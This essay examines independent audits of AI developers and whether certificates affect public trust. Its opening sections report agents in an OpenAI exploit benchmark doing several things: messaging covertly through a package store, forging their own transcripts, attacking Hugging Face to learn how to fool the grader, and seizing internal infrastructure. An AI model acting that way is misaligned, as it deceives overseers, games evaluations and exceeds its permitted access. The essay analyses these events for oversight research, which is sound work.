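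The additional transcripts changed the answer to one of the seven questions. On their third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had learned to forge parts of their own transcripts, so that an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained forgeries. All the forgeries looked like small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out more skillful ones that left no trace. They would probably have missed the forgeries if OpenAI had limited them to the original two days.

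The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, in the time available, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Once, an agent had given malicious code a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Having another developer's model reread a sample would be a sensible precaution in future.

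### Two accounts of the same attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by capturing a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target system. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that one or two agents were previously believed to be responsible. The investigators searched for agents that had tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

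OpenAI published its own report on the same day, covering much that the outside reviewers weren't allowed to examine. According to the report, a security tool detected suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 19 July, after the attack, agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

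OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. But CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so its work may be closer to a first-party assessment than an independent one under ISO/IEC's definitions.

The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it.

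Storing answers more securely can protect a developer against agents that try to steal them, but it would not stop agents that already have the answers and try to deceive the grader.

The reports also seem to conflict on the forged records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, while Wijk and colleagues found forged entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if OpenAI's monitors use a different log. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so the conflict remains unresolved in the two reports.

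OpenAI says that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. No outside party has checked this claim either. An auditor could test it by running the same tasks with and without them, if OpenAI provided the model.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. The outside report only summarises the instructions. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's own account, which included code and evidence from its systems. Investigators of this attack could use Hugging Face's records, but if agents misbehave entirely within a developer's own systems, there may be no records other than the developer's.

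### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that wasn't already public. The private version of their report contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. It also removed details of how the main model was trained and used.

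The investigators state on the first page that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. This statement is useful because it tells readers whether the people who saw everything think something important is missing. The report also discloses who did the work, what they could see and what they received from OpenAI, which are the areas where Staufer and colleagues found earlier evaluation reports weakest.

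However, the reliability of such a statement depends on who makes it. OpenAI saw six drafts and commented on structure, emphasis and tone as well as confidential details. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during editing, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but their account confirms that dependence on access can affect a report.

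### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes a report arguing that the risk from its models is acceptably low, and METR examines the argument. Reviewing an existing argument is quicker than building one from nothing, but the developer chooses the evidence the review starts from.

METR (2025) conducted the first of these reviews, of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete, and the reasoning mostly clear. Anthropic had shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could also assess the redactions, which it considered justified on balance.

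METR had more non-public material for its 2026 reviews. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists five passages that Anthropic redacted from an earlier public report, a draft of the company's internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An internal review is especially useful to an auditor because it can show where the company's staff had doubts.

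In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR published this review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. This is probably the clearest example so far of an outside reviewer making a developer's public statements more accurate. Because METR published both reviews, readers can see what it had objected to. With only the second, they might have thought Anthropic's argument was sound from the beginning.

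Anthropic's next risk report came out on 14 August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, it ran to 186 pages and raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had missed a gap in one of its safety classifiers for eleven months. An auditor who tested the classifier regularly might have found the gap much earlier.

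thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, had the authority to request an outside review of this report but had not done so. METR did review two sections, and published its conclusions on 20 October and 5 November. Readers therefore waited about ten weeks for the first review and twelve for the second. In the meantime, METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

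### Reviews that cover more than one model

METR has also tried to examine whole companies instead of single models or documents. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk of harm from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and see non-public evidence. METR sent each company a private report, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence it could publish. METR says they had no editorial control over the rest.

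The report documented dozens of incidents in which agents had violated their users' or developers' intentions. No developer's own report could have given the public this view across companies, because a company rarely knows what has gone wrong at its rivals. When the attack on Hugging Face became public a few months later, it was already clear that OpenAI was not the only developer whose agents misbehaved.

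Two narrower reviews tested companies' internal monitoring, the systems meant to detect agent misbehavior. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood also found new weaknesses.

The OpenAI test partly makes up for the narrow scope of the August investigation. In August, OpenAI said it had improved its monitoring, but the investigators could not assess that claim. By October, outsiders had at least tried to get past the monitoring. Checking whether a company has fixed a known problem is one of the most useful things an auditor can do, and three weeks seems more realistic for that than six days.

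| Review | What outsiders could see | Time | What the developer could keep out of the public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts and interviews with nine researchers, but not the main model | Six days on site | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report | Anthropic's evidence and its unredacted draft | Published with or soon after the report | Passages that Anthropic redacted, with METR's opinion on whether this was justified |
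| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, their reasoning and other non-public evidence | One-month assessment period | Non-public evidence that the company had not approved |

### Moving evaluators inside

Each of these reviews began with a new negotiation over access. Embedded evaluation would avoid much of this negotiation by giving outside evaluators a continuing place inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

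Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR and others in October. In November, OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. An outsider with access only to Anthropic's products could hardly have made that assessment.

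The terms of the August investigation are a useful minimum for judging these agreements. The investigators had to ask for each set of data and accept a list of questions, and OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information. Those terms fell well short of what the AI Evaluator Forum asks for in its open letter. But OpenAI let the investigators describe the limits on their work, and every embedded evaluator should have at least that right. If a developer refuses to hand over training records, reporting the refusal in one sentence reveals no trade secrets and helps readers judge how far to trust the conclusion.

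The number of evaluators also matters because one can repeat another's work, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. The four organisations at OpenAI could not do this if each studied a separate topic and none had the access to check the others.

### The dispute over publication

The argument over editorial freedom continued after the companies publicly promised it. In October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that people who had worked inside one company might take what they learned to a rival.

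Concern about leaks through evaluators is reasonable. An evaluator who learns how a company trained its best model could save a competitor months of work by describing it, without copying any files. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

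Trade secrets and evidence about risk are often the same information. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap could lead to arguments and redactions. In the Hugging Face report, for example, OpenAI removed details of the main model's training as intellectual property, but readers would like to know whether something in that training made the model so willing to break rules. Both sides could be acting in good faith and still disagree about whether the public should see those details.

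One solution is to let the developer remove the technical detail but not the conclusion. An evaluator could then write that a change in training had made deception more likely, without describing the change. If the developer objected even to that, a third party with access to the full report could decide, since the evaluator would be a poor judge of what is commercially sensitive and the developer of what the public needs to know.

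Reuters also described two possible protections against leaks. Company employees might watch embedded teams as they work, and evaluators might have to avoid working at two companies at once. The limit on evaluators seems fairly harmless if it applies to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could not have worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI this autumn, and few other groups could take its place. The monitoring is more worrying, because an engineer is less likely to criticise a manager's decision in front of another employee.

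Evaluators who spend months inside a company may also become less impartial. As they get to know the staff and hear the reasons for each compromise, they may start to find those reasons persuasive. Short and colleagues found at most a small effect of this kind among auditors who returned to a factory, but an embedded evaluator would spend far more time with the people under review.

Replacing part of the team each year would help, as long as enough people who understand the company's systems stay. Colleagues at the evaluator's organisation who never visit the company could also read the evidence and challenge the draft.

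### A baseline for disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, is the best-known attempt to measure how much AI developers disclose. It awards up to 100 points, one for each kind of information a developer discloses. The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The later edition used some new criteria and included companies the index had not scored before, so the fall overstates how much any one company's disclosure got worse.

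In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic received a point for explaining how it obtains training data because its documents list the sources, such as public web pages, paid contractors and users who agreed to share their data. The point is for disclosing the sources, so an auditor would still have to check whether the list is accurate and complete.

The index can't yet show whether audits improve transparency, because most of the deeper reviews took place in 2026, after its latest scores. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI scored much higher next time, other factors could also explain the increase, such as new state laws and preparations to sell shares to the public. Developers that invite auditors may also have already been planning to disclose more.

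A better comparison would track individual claims within a company. Researchers could list the safety claims a developer published before an audit, record which ones the auditor examined, and count how many examined and unexamined claims the developer later corrected or withdrew. METR's two reviews in May provide one such case. The index would probably give Anthropic the same score before and after such a correction, because the company disclosed its argument both times.

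## Whether audits and certificates change trust

A developer that corrects a false claim after an audit has become more transparent, whatever the public thinks. Trust is harder to assess, because a rise in trust can be good or bad. In most experiments on AI labels, people said they trusted a system more when it had a certificate. There is much less evidence that certificates make people use a system more, and very little that people can tell a careful audit from a careless one.

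### Well-placed trust

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that audits matter because they can reveal who is trustworthy and who isn't. She rejects the common assumption that their purpose is to increase trust. Trusting someone helps you only if they deserve it, as Bernard Madoff's investors discovered. Distrust can be misplaced too, as when parents refused the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust" the proper aim.

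O'Neill also argues that more disclosure doesn't secure this kind of trust. An audit should give an organisation a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use, but it can easily do only the first. Medical consent forms protect doctors from liability, but many patients can't understand them and might trust a simpler, honest explanation more. Simplifying can also hide differences, since school league tables are easy to read only because they treat passes in every subject as equal. Anthropic's 186-page risk report is probably as hard for most of the company's customers to understand as consent forms are for many patients.

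O'Neill's evidence that accountability has failed to raise trust is weaker. Polls generally showed trust falling over the twenty or thirty years in which accountability became stricter. But governments often tighten the rules after a scandal, and the scandal itself could have lowered trust. O'Neill accepts that real malpractice explains some of the decline.

O'Neill goes too far in calling the empirical study of trust "largely a distraction". A good audit report can't help people who don't believe it, and people can lose a lot by trusting too little. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants delegated too few decisions to AI systems even when they knew how accurate the systems were.

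People may also want an audit for reasons other than the evidence it provides. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to make eight choices each between two hiring systems whose features varied at random. An independent bias audit raised the chance that people chose a system by 6.8 percentage points. A right to human review after a rejection raised it by 15.6 points, and having a human make the final decision raised it by about 27. The audit's effect was about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants.

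Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants value fair procedures partly for their own sake. Applicants didn't value bias audits or human review more when the error rate was higher. A bias audit compares groups, so its usefulness need not depend on the overall error rate, but that doesn't explain the result for human review. The suggestion is a reasonable reply to anyone who sees audits only as a source of information. However, people who value an audit regardless of what it achieves might also reward a company for a useless one.

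*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that independent certification can earn trust that developers can't earn by vouching for themselves. A certificate could give non-experts the simple evidence O'Neill wants them to have. The paper concedes that industry can capture certifiers, and calls for public-interest governance and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach consistent results. Privacy seals on websites show what can happen without such protections.

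### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether certified sites deserved more trust than others. A journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, followed in 2011.

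The study covered about half a million of the most popular websites and used test results from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each site's forms and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

These tests found that 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy (5.4 per cent), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without it (2.5 per cent). A well-informed visitor should therefore have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

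Edelman explains this by adverse selection. The sites that least deserve a certificate have a lot to gain from one, so a lax certifier attracts them. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and charged up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything.

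The problem seems to have grown over time. TRUSTe's first members were mostly reputable companies, which gave the seal a good name that others could later exploit. None of the 61 sites certified in July 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 5.4 per cent figure is higher because it covers only popular sites.) The comparison over time assumes that sites that behaved badly when SiteAdvisor tested them had always done so.

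Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. But such errors would explain the gap only if they affected certified sites more often. This could happen if certified sites were more complex and so had more ways to fail, yet the gap remained when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

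A better defence of TRUSTe is that its rules allowed much of what SiteAdvisor penalised. A site could send people hundreds of emails a week and still comply. That makes TRUSTe look less negligent, but it doesn't help visitors who took the seal as a sign of generally good conduct.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 sites (about 1 per cent) were untrustworthy. With so few sites, the difference from uncertified ones could be chance. BBBOnLine's checks were slow, it issued only a few hundred certificates, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants. A stricter certifier therefore can't count on customers preferring it.

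### What a label does to stated trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, an early study of AI labels. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They answered the question "how much would you trust the AI in the scenario presented?" on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read about a real Swiss label for digital services and answered again, this time assuming the AI had received it.

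Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8 and 5 points respectively. The study had no control group, and participants could easily guess why the researchers asked the same question twice, so the true effect may be smaller.

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in three experiments by showing the label to only some participants. Most participants judged MyJob, a fictional system that decides which applicants get an interview. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing up to €100,000 through a bank's advisor. One group read that the AI advisor had a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, and a second read that a formal mathematical proof had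 shown that it worked correctly. A third group read nothing about quality checks, and a fourth had a human advisor.

The studies used different scales, so the table shows each change as a share of the full scale. For de Almeida and colleagues, it shows the change in trust in the system's competence.

| Experiment | Participants | What they saw | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 | Label, high-stakes use | +9% |
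| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 | Label, low-stakes use | +7% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first | 128 | Simple label | +16% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second | 232 | Simple label | +34% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second | 232 | Label listing seven principles | +44% |
| De Almeida and colleagues, third | 846 | Label listing seven principles | +13% |
| Tausch and colleagues | 520 | Certificate or formal proof | About −3%, which could be chance |

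The simple label had twice the effect in de Almeida and colleagues' second experiment as in the first, although the label and the task were the same. Both samples came from social media and direct messages. The third experiment is probably the best guide because its sample was larger and chosen to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. But the researchers told the comparison group that the system had not received a certificate. This may have lowered the group's trust, and companies rarely advertise that a product has no certificate.

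The result from Tausch and colleagues is hard to attribute to chance. A rough calculation from their data suggests that the certificate is unlikely to have raised trust by more than 3 per cent of the scale. The wording may explain the difference, because participants read that the certificate "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Few companies would print that beside a seal, but an honest auditor might insist on such a caveat. If labels build trust mainly when their limits go unmentioned, much of that trust is probably misplaced.

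### Can people tell a strict audit from a weak one?

None of these experiments compared a strict audit with a weak one. The closest comparison was between a simple label and one that listed seven principles, such as fairness. The detailed label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.55 points more than the simple label did, on a seven-point scale. Readers learned from it more about what the experts had looked for but not how thoroughly they had checked, so a lax certifier could use the same list.

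People seem to care who carries out an audit. In a survey experiment with 3,002 people, participants rewarded companies for having an audit, but valued internal audits less than external ones. This preference is sensible, although the example of TRUSTe shows that an external certifier can also be unreliable.

An audit's result may affect trust less than it should. For *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Americans about election audits. How officials conducted the audit affected confidence much more than what it found, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. This can be reasonable for elections, since a few miscounted votes rarely change the winner, but for the legal chatbot, the difference between 44 and 78 per cent accuracy should matter a great deal.

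People also misunderstand what auditors have checked. Tausch and colleagues cite Houston and Taylor's study of WebTrust, a seal that covered online shops' business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products. In the interviews by Scharowski and colleagues, the label's security criteria matched what 11 of 12 people had in mind, but its criteria for "fair user interaction" did so for only two.

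Researchers could test the effect of audits on trust directly by letting people choose between real chatbots and paying them for good decisions. If participants understood the audits, they would rely much more on a pass from an auditor known to catch 80 per cent of defects than on a pass from an auditor known to catch 10 per cent.

### What people say and what they do

All the label experiments measured what people said they would do. Tausch and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour by asking people how much imaginary money they would invest. The average was about €51,700 with no quality check, €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof, but these differences could be due to chance. People who reported more trust invested more, though trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in the amounts.

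Behaviour in real markets suggests that some seals influence customers. Edelman points out that a website can test its seal by showing it to a random half of its visitors and comparing sales, and that hundreds of companies renewed their TRUSTe certificates every year. Edelman also cites a study of shopping sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. Lenders and voters have also responded to audits. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of whether certificates change which AI systems people use.

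### What polls can tell us

Public trust in AI is low but may be rising. Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* (2026) describes a commercial research firm's survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, in which 30 per cent trusted AI this year, up from 26 per cent in 2025. Trust in AI is not quite the same as trust in the companies that make it. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) asks how far people trust each company's brand "to do the right thing". O'Neill's complaint about polls applies here, because someone might trust a developer's chatbot with a recipe but not trust the developer to protect its model from theft.

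Americans want someone to check AI developers. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a survey of 2,000 US adults, found very strong support for oversight of the most powerful AI systems. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which the public preferred evaluation by independent experts to both company self-assessment and government testing. When Just Capital (2026) asked 1,000 US adults in August who should oversee AI, only 18 per cent chose an industry coalition, and 20 per cent weren't sure.

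This support for audits is not evidence that they raise trust. People may want audits because they distrust developers, and they may still distrust them after a clean report. They may also distrust the auditors, as METR's critics do. Even if trust in the six signatories of the White House accord rises next year, a poll won't show whether the audits caused it, because better products or fewer hacking incidents could have the same effect.

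### When an audit should lower trust

A published bad finding will often reduce trust, and it should if the finding is correct. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in AI advice. Among 250 people without the interface, the average score for intending to rely on the advice fell from about 4.2 to 3.6 after the researchers debriefed them. In the group with the interface, the score was already down to about 3.2 before the debriefing and then fell to 2.8. The result suggests that people can trust a system less when they learn how it has behaved, although a debriefing is not an audit report.

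The loss of trust can also spread to systems that don't deserve it. In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, people who had seen a certified system rated an uncertified one about 0.3 points lower for competence, on a seven-point scale, than people who had not. A small developer might have a good product but no money for an audit. Developers that publish bad results may also look worse than rivals that publish nothing, which would discourage them from inviting auditors.

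Average trust is a poor measure of an audit's success. Suppose 60 per cent of people in both North Dakota and Vermont would follow a chatbot's answer on abortion law, and they then read that it is right 44 per cent of the time in North Dakota and 99 per cent in Vermont. If reliance falls to 30 per cent in North Dakota and rises to 90 per cent in Vermont, the average across two equal groups is still 60 per cent. A survey that reported only the average would find no effect, although the audit had helped people in both states. Researchers could detect the improvement by asking people how accurate they think the chatbot is in their state and comparing their answers with the audited figure.
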